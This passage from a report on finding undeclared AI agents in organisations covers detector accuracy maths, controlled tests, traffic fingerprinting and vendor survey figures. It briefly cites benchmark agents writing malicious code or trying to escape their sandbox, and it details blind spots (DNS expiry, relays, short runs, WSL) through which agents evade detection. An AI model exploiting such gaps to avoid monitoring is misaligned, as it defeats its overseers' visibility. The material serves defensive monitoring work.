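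None of these works compares real agents with real non-AI automation on timing and volume, so it is still unknown whether those features can distinguish an agent from similar non-AI automation. A detector based on them would also need to record packets at a point on the network path, and it would give the probability that a connection belongs to an agent without identifying the program or the user.

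### Base rates

Even a detector that separates most agents from most other software can produce mostly false alerts, because agents are rare. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 automated processes, of which 100 are agents. Its detector flags 90% of the agents (its recall) and 2% of the other processes (its false-alarm rate). It therefore raises 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its alerts are correct (its precision).

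In general, if p is the share of processes that are agents, r is recall and q is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = rp / (rp + q(1 − p))

When p is small, q matters far more than r, as a few variations on the example show.

| Case | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
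| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Team searches only 1,000 processes, 80 of them agents | 72 | 18 | 80% |

The improvement that takes the least effort is to search where agents are common, such as on developers' laptops (last row). This misses the 20 agents elsewhere.

A detector with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alerts if the thing it detects is rare. People who hear those figures usually expect most alerts to be right. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy, judging an alarm by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick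 people test positive.

Axelsson then applied the calculation to a small computer site that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At that rate, if it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of correct alarms falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

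Shadow agents are probably more common than that. At the 1% share in the table, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough for 90% precision. But the 1% is an assumption, just as Axelsson described his own probabilities as subjective. The result also depends on what the team counts as a case. A build tool that starts 500 times a day is 500 cases if the team counts process starts and one case if it counts programs, and the number of false alerts rises with the number of cases.

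How many false alerts people will tolerate is also uncertain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false. Checking the alerts may still be manageable if it only has to be done once. At ten minutes each, the 288 alerts in the example take 48 hours. Many false alerts about agents also come from the same few programs, so an analyst who has identified a build tool can add it to a list of known software and need not check it again. Intruders would try to disguise their software as something on the list, but most people who run shadow agents aren't trying to avoid detection.

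Rarity also distorts published accuracy figures. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues tested whether the 13 methods could recognise agents on malicious tasks. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, yet seven caught fewer than half the malicious runs. The test set held 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled every run harmless would have been 90% accurate.

A team can improve precision by requiring a second signal before it acts. In the example, the odds that a process is an agent start at 1 to 99. An alert multiplies them by 45, the ratio of 90% to 2%, which gives 45 to 99, or the same 31% as before. A second alert, from a signal with the same error rates, multiplies the odds by 45 again, which gives 2,025 to 99, or 95%. But this works only if the two signals' errors are independent. Two behavioural rules will both flag npm install for the same reason.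 A behavioural rule and a list of model providers' addresses are a better pair, because their errors tend to involve different programs.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and to ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. For shadow agents, a team might wait to see whether a program triggers a second alert. But a build tool that triggers a rule once will trigger it again, so a repeat of the same alert adds little evidence.

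### Short runs and scan intervals

If an agent starts at a random time and runs for five minutes, and scans take place every hour, the chance that a scan falls within the run is 5/60, or 1/12. For a run of length d and an interval T between scans, the chance is d/T, as long as d is shorter than T.

Scans are more likely to catch an agent that runs repeatedly. The chance that 20 independent runs all escape is (11/12)²⁰, or about 18%, so the scans have about an 82% chance of catching at least one. Reaching 95% takes 35 runs. The first catch comes on the twelfth run on average, so an agent that runs once each working day, at varying times, has an expected time to detect of more than two weeks. If an agent runs continuously, the next scan catches it, after half an hour on average.

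These figures assume that runs are independent, but the runs of a scheduled job are not. If a job starts at 20 minutes past every hour and finishes at 25 past, a scan that runs on the hour will miss every run, whether there are 20 or 2,000. Among many such jobs with different starting minutes, the scan catches a twelfth every time and never catches the rest. Canale and Soulis saw the same effect in their tests, where regular scans of a regular agent kept falling at nearly the same point in its cycle.

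Scanning at a random minute in each hour solves this. Each scan then has an independent 1/12 chance of finding the fixed job, so the 82% chance of discovery after 20 hours applies to it. Canale and Soulis's detector scans two minutes after each login and hourly from then on. The scan minute may therefore change from day to day on a laptop whose owner logs in at different times, but not on a machine that stays logged in for weeks.

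More frequent scans also help, and they need little computing power. One scan with this detector uses about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so scanning every five minutes would use roughly two minutes a day. These scans would catch every run of five minutes or longer, but would miss a five-second script 59 times out of 60. Continuous logging would record that script, but it would also bring back the base-rate problem, with far more cases to judge.

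The run length d in the formula actually means the time during which a scan can read the evidence, which can be much shorter than the run. If the provider uses a shared address, this time ends when the DNS cache entry expires. An agent that opens one connection at nine and keeps it open until five may be identifiable for only the first five minutes, so an hourly scan is no more likely to catch it than to catch a five-minute script. Rules that require two signals at once shorten the time further, because an agent might hold a connection for half the time but have a shell open for only a few seconds during that period.

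### Estimating how many agents nobody found

Some agents will appear in no log, but an organisation can estimate how many it has missed using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time. For agents, two detection sources can take the place of the two catches.

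Suppose network logs reveal 66 undeclared agents and endpoint sensors reveal 80, with 36 on both lists. Together the sources have found 110 different agents, as many as the first comparison in the earlier reconciliation example, if every record there had been a real agent. The endpoint sensors found 36 of the 66 agents on the network list, or 55%. If they also found 55% of all agents, their 80 finds imply a total of about 147:

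N ≈ (66 × 80) / 36 ≈ 147

Subtracting the 110 known agents leaves about 37 that neither source found. Because these numbers are small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 123 to 169.

The formula assumes that the set of agents stays the same during both searches, that every record is a real agent, and that the analyst matched the two lists correctly. Matching errors have a large effect. If the analyst fails to pair six of the 36 shared agents because they appear under different names, the overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 176. The team should therefore remove duplicates and records of agents that no longer exist before calculating the estimate.

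The formula also assumes that an agent found by one source is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This assumption is the method's weakest point for shadow agents. If another 60 agents ran in containers on developers' laptops and used local models, they would appear in neither source. They would add nothing to the 66, the 80 or the 36, so the estimate would stay at 147 while the true number would be 207.

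The estimate can be too low even when every agent has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 100 well-known products, each with a 90% chance of appearing in each source, and 100 home-made scripts, each with a 10% chance. Each source finds about 100 agents, and about 82 are on both lists, so the estimate is 122 when the true number is 200. Estimating products and scripts separately would correct this in principle, but only about one script would be on both lists. If two were, the estimate for scripts would fall from 100 to 50, and if none were, it would be infinite.

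The estimate can also be too high, for example when the network logs cover only the office and the endpoint sensors are mostly on travelling staff's laptops, so the two lists share few agents. Still, commercial tools tend to have the same blind spots, because most of them search for the same well-known products. When both sources cover the same machines well, it is safer to read the estimate as a probable minimum.

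A team can test this by running some harmless agents of its own, including home-made ones, and counting how many its sensors find. Declared agents offer a similar check. In the earlier reconciliation example, the sensors recorded 170 of the 182 declared agents that ran, or 93%. They probably find a smaller share of undeclared agents, because an approved agent is more likely to be a known product on a managed machine.

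### When agent-made tools multiply

All the calculations so far treat the number of agents as fixed. Canale and Soulis ask how it might grow if agents create further tools. They start with ordinary shadow IT, in which employees adopt unapproved tools one at a time and a constant share of those tools disappears each month because the organisation finds and removes them or people stop using them. The number of tools then levels off. If 1,000 employees each adopt one tool every 20 months and 5% of tools disappear each month, the number settles at 1,000.

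Agents change this in two ways. They make it much cheaper for an employee to create a tool, and some of the tools they leave behind can create more tools without anybody's involvement. The model counts all unapproved scripts, automations, packages and MCP servers together:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here Xₜ is the number of such tools in month t, and Aₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, each of whom creates ρ tools a month through it. A share δ of the tools disappears each month. A share φ of the tools is agentic, meaning that they can create other tools, and each agentic tool creates σ new ones a month.

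The threshold is σφ = δ. Below it, the stock levels off at ρN/(δ − σφ) once all N employees use an agent. Above it, tools multiply faster than they disappear, so the stock grows exponentially even if employees stop creating anything. At the threshold, the stock grows by a constant number each month.

For example, suppose 1,000 employees have 10,000 tools, and a tenth of the tools are agentic and each make one new tool a month, adding 1,000 in total. If 5% of all tools are retired each month, the loss is 500, so the stock grows by 5% a month even if employees add nothing, and doubles in about 14 months. If 15% are retired, the loss is 1,500, and the total stays at 10,000 when employees add 500 tools a month, or half a tool each. Canale and Soulis point out that, with these illustrative values, retirement stops the exponential growth but leaves ten tools per employee, ten times as many as in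 ordinary shadow IT.

Detection affects only δ in the equation. An organisation cannot deliberately remove a tool it has not found, so a detector with low recall keeps that part of δ small. Tools that are found still have to be removed, so a team that finds 30% of its unapproved tools each month and retires half of those adds 15 percentage points to δ. Other measures affect other terms. Approved alternatives reduce Aₜ, restrictions on permissions and MCP servers reduce ρ and σ, and a policy on automations can reduce φ.

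Canale and Soulis say that the rates have not been measured, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The crucial unknown is σ. They cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which the share of usage going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% in a little over a year. This shows that agents increasingly act, but not that the things they make go on to make others. The equation also builds in exponential growth above the threshold and leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating.

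The single value for δ is also questionable. Many agent-made scripts may serve one purpose and never run again, so abandonment alone could keep δ well above σφ. But if the agentic ones are scheduled jobs that nobody remembers to switch off, they will outlast the rest, and an average δ will make the situation look safer than it is. To find out which side of the threshold it is on, an organisation would have to count how many of each month's new tools were created by another tool instead of a person. This requires logs that record which program created each script or scheduled job.

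## Controlled tests of agent detectors

Canale and Soulis tested four detectors, including their own, on one Windows laptop. They ran 12 imitation agents, three other pieces of AI software and nine harmless programs, and recorded which ones each detector flagged. They know of no earlier academic test that compares purely behavioural rules with a detector that combines several kinds of evidence.

### The laptop and the programs

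The laptop, the first author's development machine, ran the consumer edition of Windows 11 and had real AI tools installed. In each trial, Canale and Soulis started one of the programs, waited eight seconds for it to settle, observed it for 24 seconds and stopped it. Their own detector scanned three times in those 24 seconds, while the three simpler ones checked the lists of processes and connections about once a second. They ran the whole series five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. A detector scored a hit if it flagged the program in most of the five runs.

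Most of the imitation agents were scripts that sent a request to a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key, so the provider refused every request and charged nothing. After each request, the script ran a harmless command in a shell it kept open. No language model directed any of the imitation agents. The scripts produced the same kinds of processes and connections on the laptop as a real agent, but their activity was steadier because real agents pause and often close their connections between requests.

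The 12 agents differed mainly in how they reached a model. Six contacted Anthropic, which reserves an address range for its service. Four contacted OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. One used a relay, and one used a stand-in for a local model. One agent started an MCP server, and another controlled a browser instead of a shell. One ran under a renamed copy of its interpreter. The twelfth ran intermittently, making a call every ten seconds, closing the connection five seconds later, and opening a new shell only briefly each time.

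The three AI components were an MCP server on its own, a process that had loaded a library for running models, and a program that called a model but had no tools. None of these is an agent, so they do not count towards precision or recall.

Three of the nine harmless programs were copies of three of the agents, except that they contacted the Python package index, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph (an interface to Microsoft 365 data) instead of a model provider. Five others repeated ordinary development jobs, such as installing an npm package, copying a code repository or building a program. The last ran version-control commands in a loop, in a shell whose inherited settings included a model's address. A shell inherits such settings on any machine where the developer has configured a company gateway to a model for all programs.

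An AI coding agent ran the tests and at first interfered with them. When one of the programs started an MCP server, the detector attributed the server to the coding agent, which was its ancestor in the process tree. Canale and Soulis then removed this link by starting each program through a launcher that exited immediately.

### Linking behaviour to the service contacted

The detector's main rule for agents without a product name is the probable-agent rule, which requires both a connection to a model and a shell. The detector first compares every open non-browser connection with a catalogue of 184 AI service entries, using reserved address ranges and the DNS cache. It marks each process with a match as connected to a model, and only then looks for a shell or interpreter among that process's children and grandchildren.

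Starting a shell raises an alert only if the detector has already marked the program that starts it. A build tool may start dozens of shells without raising an alert, because it connects to a package server and the detector never marks it. A twin raises no alert for the same reason.

A connection can also produce a finding without a shell. The finding has medium confidence if the connection goes to a reserved range, which counted as a detection in the test, and low confidence if it goes to a shared address, which did not. The four agents that used OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq could therefore be detected only through the probable-agent rule. Separate rules cover local models, MCP servers, and relays whose address appears in a setting.

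The three simpler detectors each used less evidence:

- The signature rule flagged a process if its file name was that of a known product.
- The interpreter rule flagged an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its children or grandchildren.
- The any-process rule applied the same test to every program.

### Results

These are the results with an ordinary user's rights.

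| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% | 1 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% | 1 |
| Combined detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 |

The signature rule found none of the imitation agents because the test gave them no product names. It did find the real AI products on the laptop.

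Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, but missed the agent with the local model, which had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule also missed the agent under a renamed interpreter, because it identifies interpreters by file name. Among the programs already running on the laptop, the any-process rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, which both keep encrypted connections open and start shells.

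The two precision figures near 70% depend on which harmless programs were tested. Canale and Soulis built three of the nine to be indistinguishable from agents by behaviour. Without these twins, each rule would have raised one false alarm among the six remaining programs, and precision would have been about 90%. Adding more twins would have lowered it below 70%. The test is better evidence of which harmless programs cause false alarms than of how often false alarms would occur in an office.

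With administrator rights, the combined detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again raised no false alarms. The extra rights mainly give access to other users' processes and to Windows's history of programs that have run, and neither matters for detecting an agent running under the user's own account.

### Why the perfect score flatters the detector

Two of the 12 detections occurred in only three of the five runs. Counting each run separately, the detector found an agent in 56 of 60 attempts, or 93%. One of the two inconsistent detections was of the agent that used OpenAI. DNS answers for OpenAI's service expire within 60 seconds, and the laptop sometimes received one that was about to expire, so the entry was gone before the first scan, which ran less than nine seconds after the agent started. The other was of the intermittent agent, which the detector missed in all five administrator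 runs.

Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector using the same cases they later scored it on. The first version wrongly flagged the loop of version-control commands because it treated any process with a model's address in its settings as connected to a model. The next version required an actual connection. This removed the false alarm, but the detector then missed all four agents that used shared addresses. They first blamed the limited rights of an ordinary account, but the administrator runs missed them too. They then found that the detector was searching the DNS cache for the wrong kind of entry, fixed it, and reran the tests.

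The paper discloses all this, and it is a normal way to debug software. But the results on these five programs can now show only that the corrections work, not how well the detector would do on programs its makers have never examined. Excluding these five, the detector identified all eight agents and raised no false alarms on eight harmless programs.

The definition of a detection was also generous, because a finding that a process uses a model counted even without evidence that the process acts on anything. The intermittent agent's detections were of this kind, and so was the finding for the program that called a model but had no tools. The agent with the browser also counted as detected without meeting the probable-agent rule, although the detector had recorded the browser that the agent controlled. The probable-agent rule alone caught ten of the 12 agents, no more than the any-process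 rule caught, but it avoided that rule's four false alarms.

Finally, every scan ran within seconds of the agent starting, when its connection was new and its provider's name was still in the DNS cache. In normal use, the detector scans only once an hour.

### What no false alarms in nine can show

If a detector flags a share q of all harmless programs, the chance that it flags none of nine independently chosen ones is (1 − q)⁹. If q is 10%, that chance is 39%, so the detector would often pass this test without a false alarm. If q is 20%, the chance is still 13%.

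The exact 95% interval extends up to the rate at which a clean result would have a chance of only 2.5%, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end:

(1 − q)⁹ = 0.025, so q = 1 − 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 34%

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be between zero and about 34%. Excluding the program that Canale and Soulis used to correct the detector leaves eight programs and raises the upper limit to 37%. The five repetitions don't narrow the range, because running the same npm installation five times provides little evidence about other software.

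In the earlier example of 10,000 processes, 100 of them agents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave a precision of 90%. A rate of 34% would produce more than 3,300 false alerts and a precision of about 3%, even if the detector found every agent. The test results are consistent with either rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, a detector would have to be tested on about 370 different harmless programs without raising a false alarm. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,700.

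By the same calculation, finding 12 of 12 agents is compatible with a true recall of 74%. The behavioural rules' four false alarms in nine give a range of 14% to 79%, which overlaps with the combined detector's range. Canale and Soulis say that their test shows where each detector fails but is too small to rank them.

The true rate is probably well below 34%. The calculation treats the nine programs as a random sample, but they were mostly developers' tools and deliberate imitations, and the typical program on an office laptop starts no shells. However, the test hardly covered one likely source of false alarms, because few of the harmless programs used the same shared networks as the model providers. If a provider's name is in the DNS cache and leads to a shared address, the detector marks every process connected to that address, including one that is downloading from an unrelated website.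 If that process also has a shell, the detector labels it a probable agent.

### Agents that are visible only part of the time

The intermittent agent's calls and the detector's scans both came at regular intervals, so detection depended on whether they happened to coincide. Across 15 runs of two versions of the detector, the agent was found whenever the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, and missed whenever that scan began up to a second later, because the agent had by then closed its connection.

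To remove the coincidence, Canale and Soulis ran the same agent for about seven minutes and scanned 40 times at random intervals of 4 to 11 seconds. The agent had an open connection during 18 scans. The detector reported the agent in 15 of the 40 scans (38%, 95% interval 23% to 54%), and all 15 reports were based on the connection to Anthropic's reserved range. Only four scans caught the connection and a shell at the same time, which the probable-agent rule requires.

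The chance of detection per scan was 15 in 40 for agents whose provider does not use a shared address, but only 4 in 40 for agents whose provider does, because the detector needs both signals to identify them. If an agent works all day and the detector scans at a random moment in each hour, reaching a 95% chance of at least one detection takes seven scans, or about one working day, at the higher rate and 29 scans, or nearly four working days, at the lower rate. Both figures come from one artificial pattern of calls, and how much of the time real agents keep a connection and a shell open is unknown.

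A second experiment measured how long the detector could recognise a connection to a shared address. For each of the four providers with such addresses, an imitation agent opened one connection and kept it open while the detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Canale and Soulis did this three times, for a total of 12 agents and 288 scans. All 12 agents stayed connected to the end, but the detector recognised their connections in only 168 of the 288 scans, and never later than 295 seconds after the start.

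The detector stopped recognising a connection when the DNS entry expired. This took two to five minutes for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. For OpenAI, the three repetitions gave very different results: the detector recognised the connection for 55 seconds in one, for only ten in the next, and never in the last.

Agents that keep reconnecting are easier to recognise. In a further phase, the agents closed each connection two seconds after a call and had to repeat the DNS lookup for the next one. The detector then recognised 25 of the 31 connections it could observe, including some opened long after the first DNS entry had expired. An hourly scan therefore works better on an agent that makes scattered calls through a shared address than on one that holds a single connection all day, provided that the scan runs while a connection is open.

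A sensor could avoid the problem by keeping its own record of recent DNS lookups, but it would then have to run continuously. For continuous logs such as Sysmon's, Canale and Soulis suggest, but did not test, a rule for flagging processes that look up a model provider's domain and then start a shell.

### Classes of agent the detector missed

Three more programs tested weaknesses that Canale and Soulis already knew about, and the detector missed all three in every run. One reached its model through a relay that was neither in the catalogue nor named in any setting. The behavioural rules did flag this agent, but they would also flag its harmless twin. Another ran for five seconds, as many home-made scripts do, and finished before the scan. The last ran inside the Linux environment built into Windows, which the detector cannot inspect.

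Another class of agents uses a shared address and never starts a shell. The detector may notice the connection, but the finding stays below the alert threshold.

### Classifying encrypted traffic

An observer on the network doesn't depend on scan times, because it can record every packet. Privacy researchers have run most of the experiments with such recordings, to find out what an eavesdropper could learn. A company could use the same methods on its own network.

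*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, a classifier that tries to tell which agent a person is using. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. They wrote 150 prompts for each, used an automated browser to submit them, and recorded the traffic. The final data set held 7,311 recordings. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each direction, and passes the counts to a neural network.

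The classifier's average F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 0.866. The score fell only slightly, to 0.848, when the researchers added 428 recordings of 166 other GPTs, which the classifier should have recognised as unfamiliar. But only about one recording in 18 came from an unfamiliar agent. On a company network, most traffic would come from something outside the list of 50, so false matches would be much more common.

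GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so AgentPrint addresses agents that a search of laptops cannot find. It assumes that the observer has already spotted a conversation with the provider, for example from the provider's known addresses, and that the person uses only one agent at a time. The data also favoured AgentPrint, because the researchers left out GPTs with no special capabilities and discarded short exchanges of plain text. AgentPrint most often confused general-purpose agents that mainly produce text.

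The study also shows that such recordings can reveal personal information. The researchers used 49 volunteers' preferences among agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups each person belonged to. The right group was among the top three guesses 69% of the time, against 25% by chance. The same traffic could show an employer something it doesn't already know about an employee, unlike their occupation, such as that they keep consulting a medical agent.

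In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect the topic of a question instead of the agent. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers for each model to identify the money-laundering questions using the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every target question ranks above every unrelated one. In their results table, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 models (their text says 98%). The weakest result was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

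They also projected the classifier's precision if only one question in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For the same 17 models, projected precision was 100% as long as the classifier had to find no more than 20% of the target questions. For several models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to find half the target questions. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would cause that drop, so the projection depends on very few errors. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

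After the researchers warned the providers, OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the signal by adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. In a test with one model, this padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several words at a time, as Google and Anthropic already did, also blurs the pattern. A company that used such patterns to find agents would be relying on a leak that the providers are trying to close.

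In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, accuracy depended strongly on the test conditions. The headline accuracy for identifying a model is 97.7%, but the detailed tables give 95.7% for prompts that the classifier had not seen in training. Most of the information lies in bursts, which are unbroken series of packets in one direction, and burst features alone gave 94.2%. When the researchers reworded the prompts after training, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the setting that controls the randomness of the model's replies lowered accuracy to between 75% and 89%.

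The researchers also recorded teams of two to five agents working together on ten kinds of task. A classifier could identify the task in about 85% of cases, and in 66% to 78% of cases from the traffic of only one agent in the team. But when it was trained on teams whose members talked to each other directly and tested on teams with a central coordinator, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. All the models ran on the researchers' own server, so the recordings don't reflect the delays and shared networks of internet use.

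Li and colleagues came closer to ordinary use, because they recorded working agent software, including Claude Code, on real tasks. They hid the network addresses from the classifiers, which therefore had to rely on behaviour alone. On malicious tasks, four of the 13 methods caught nearly every attack on a website, because such attacks produce distinctive traffic. The same four missed every case in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from its sandbox, because from outside these look like ordinary programming. Eight of the methods were also tested on naming each step an agent took from a list of 47 kinds, and they were right between 36% and 46% of the time.

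A company that wanted to use any of these classifiers would need to record packets on its network and have labelled recordings of every agent or model it hopes to recognise. It would have to make new recordings whenever a provider changes how it streams replies. It would also have to separate each conversation from the laptop's other traffic, which Pouryousef and colleagues assume the observer can do correctly. None of the four studies measured false alarms on non-AI software.

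### Tests on real agents and real fleets

No published study appears to have tested an agent detector on the computers of a working organisation. Canale and Soulis come closest, with a check of the real AI products on their own test laptop. The detector agreed with a separate script on all nine entries: five installed products, three that had left files behind after being removed, and one tool that neither was supposed to report. The script shares no code with the detector but reads the same kinds of records, so both could miss the same thing. If the nine correct results were a random sample, they would be compatible with an error rate of up to 34%, by the same calculation as for the harmless programs.

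They did not run any commercial detector, so how Microsoft's discovery feature compares on real products is unknown.

As the next step, Canale and Soulis propose running their detector on a group of employees' laptops for a few weeks, without pop-up notices and reporting only total counts. This would show how common shadow agents are, what share of them are home-made, and how often the detector raises a false alarm on software that nobody chose for a test. It would not show how many agents the detector missed. Planted agents could, but showing that recall is above 95% would take 72 of them, even if the detector found every one.

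## Counts from real organisations and surveys of security staff

Several security companies publish counts of the AI tools and agents that their products find on customers' systems. Other figures come from surveys of IT and security staff about what they have discovered. Most of the companies that produce or pay for these figures sell products for finding or controlling agents, so large numbers help their sales.

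### Snyk's scan of developers' machines

In June 2026 Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, published *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk*. A developer environment here means the coding tools, extensions and settings on one developer's machine. Snyk found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server on their machines. About 43% used at least two AI coding environments, and 37% used at least three.

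None of these percentages measures the share of developers with a shadow agent, because an MCP server is not itself an agent and GitHub Copilot can be installed in an editor without anyone using its agent mode. The results also don't separate approved tools from undeclared ones. Snyk writes only that MCP servers "may be installed on developer machines outside the centralized inventory", but Canale and Soulis quote the end of that phrase as something Snyk found.

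The sample probably leans towards heavy users of AI, because it contains only developers, and some of them worked for early adopters of Snyk's product for controlling such tools. The sample covered nearly 9,700 environments, according to the release that launched the product.

Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) adds that the scan found 4,524 unique server configurations. That is almost one for each of the roughly 4,900 developers who had a server. Some of the differences may be trivial, such as file paths that vary by laptop. Even so, a team that registers MCP servers by their exact configuration should expect many failed matches.

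### The claim that security teams see a third of their AI

In August, Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) claimed that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. The numbers behind the claim appear in Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories from 3,044 customer accounts and found an average of 0.080 models and 0.241 AI components per repository. The components counted were models, agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and supporting tools. Models therefore made up about 33% of the components.

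The "third" is therefore the ratio of models to all AI components in the code. It would equal the share of components a security team sees only if the team's inventory listed every model and nothing else. The scan covered code but not inventories, so it could not test this assumption. Snyk's support for it is a remark by its technology chief, Manoj Nair, that the security leaders he talks to can name their approved models but can almost never say what is calling them.

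The other two thirds are not agents either. Most are third-party software packages, and a package that helps a program search documents has no loop and takes no actions.

A more useful figure from the same scan is that 1,004 of the 3,044 accounts (also 33%, by coincidence) had an agent framework, an MCP server or both. Of these, 237 had only MCP servers, which leaves 767 accounts, or 25% of the total, with code for building agents. However, code in a repository may never run, and a coding agent installed on a laptop may leave no trace in the repository.

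Snyk's figures show that the share of organisations with both a framework and an MCP server grew by about 60% in six months, although Snyk reports that it "nearly doubled". In the first edition, 28.4% of organisations had at least one of the two and 36% of those had both, or about 10% of the total. In the second, 505 of 3,044 accounts (17%) had both. Some of the growth may come from the change in sample, because the first edition covered only about 500 environments.

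### Reco's and Obsidian's customer networks

Reco sells software that finds and controls the applications and agents connected to a company's accounts. Its *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that small and midsize firms have 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees, and that four in five AI tools have no IT oversight. According to SC Media, Reco's "AI tools" include browser extensions and MCP servers, so an extension that rewrites emails counts as much as an agent that can delete files.

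The figure of 414 does not mean that 41% of employees have an unsanctioned tool. If Reco counts each product once per company, a firm of 50 people with 21 unsanctioned products has 420 per 1,000 employees, while a firm of 5,000 with 300 products has only 60. Small firms would then have high figures even if each employee used very few tools. It is also unclear which companies the number covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* calls it an estimate and says the report's customer data comes from large enterprises. SecurityBrief UK says these enterprises are in sectors such as finance, healthcare and retail.

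The "four in five" figure has a similar problem, because it is a share of tools, regardless of how many people use each one. An approved assistant with 10,000 users counts the same as an unapproved extension with one user. A company could route nearly all its AI use through approved products and still have 80% of its tools unsupervised.

Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can't See* comes closer to counting agents themselves. It covers more than 50 customer deployments with over 1.2 million users. The number of agents in these deployments grew from under 500 in late 2024 to nearly 95,000 by February 2026, or about 79 per 1,000 users. Some of the growth may come from customers connecting more platforms to the product, because Obsidian counts an agent only once it can see the platform the agent runs on.

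Despite the title, the page describes these as agents that Obsidian could see through the programming interfaces of approved platforms. Most have no documented owner, so many might be undeclared, but the count does not include a check against a register. Obsidian also reports that 38% of them carry at least medium risk and calls this percentage "a floor". The number of risky agents, about 36,000, is a minimum, but the percentage would fall if the unseen agents were mostly harmless.

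The company's browser extension, which it sells as the remedy, recorded nearly 70,000 more "AI-in-SaaS events" in 30 days. These events are uses of AI features inside products such as Jira, Notion and Slack, and they need not involve an agent. An employee who asks for a summary every morning creates one event a day.

| Count | Sample | What was counted | Result | Undeclared tools separated from approved ones? |
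|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk, machines | Nearly 9,700 developer environments | Developers with an MCP server | 50.8% | No |
| Snyk, code | 3,044 customer accounts | Accounts with an agent framework or MCP server | 33% | No |
| Reco | Customer networks | Unsanctioned AI tools, including extensions | 414 per 1,000 employees | Yes, by whether IT approved the tool |
| Obsidian | Over 50 deployments, 1.2 million users | Agents visible on approved platforms | Nearly 95,000 | No |

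### What security staff report

The 82% figure comes from an online survey in January 2026, in which the Cloud Security Alliance asked IT and security professionals directly about undeclared agents and received 418 responses. According to the Alliance, the survey's sponsor, Token Security, helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

The 82% are respondents whose organisations had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% of respondents said this had happened more than once. Accounts differ on what "unknown" means. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an agent or workflow that security or IT did not previously know about. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security (Simko, 2026), describes one created entirely without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. An agent that the IT department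 built without telling the security team might fit the first description but not the second. Both descriptions also include autonomous workflows, so some respondents may have counted ordinary scheduled automation with no language model.

Respondents reported agents they had already discovered, which are no longer unknown, but the press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". Organisations that found one agent may well have others, but that is an inference from the responses.

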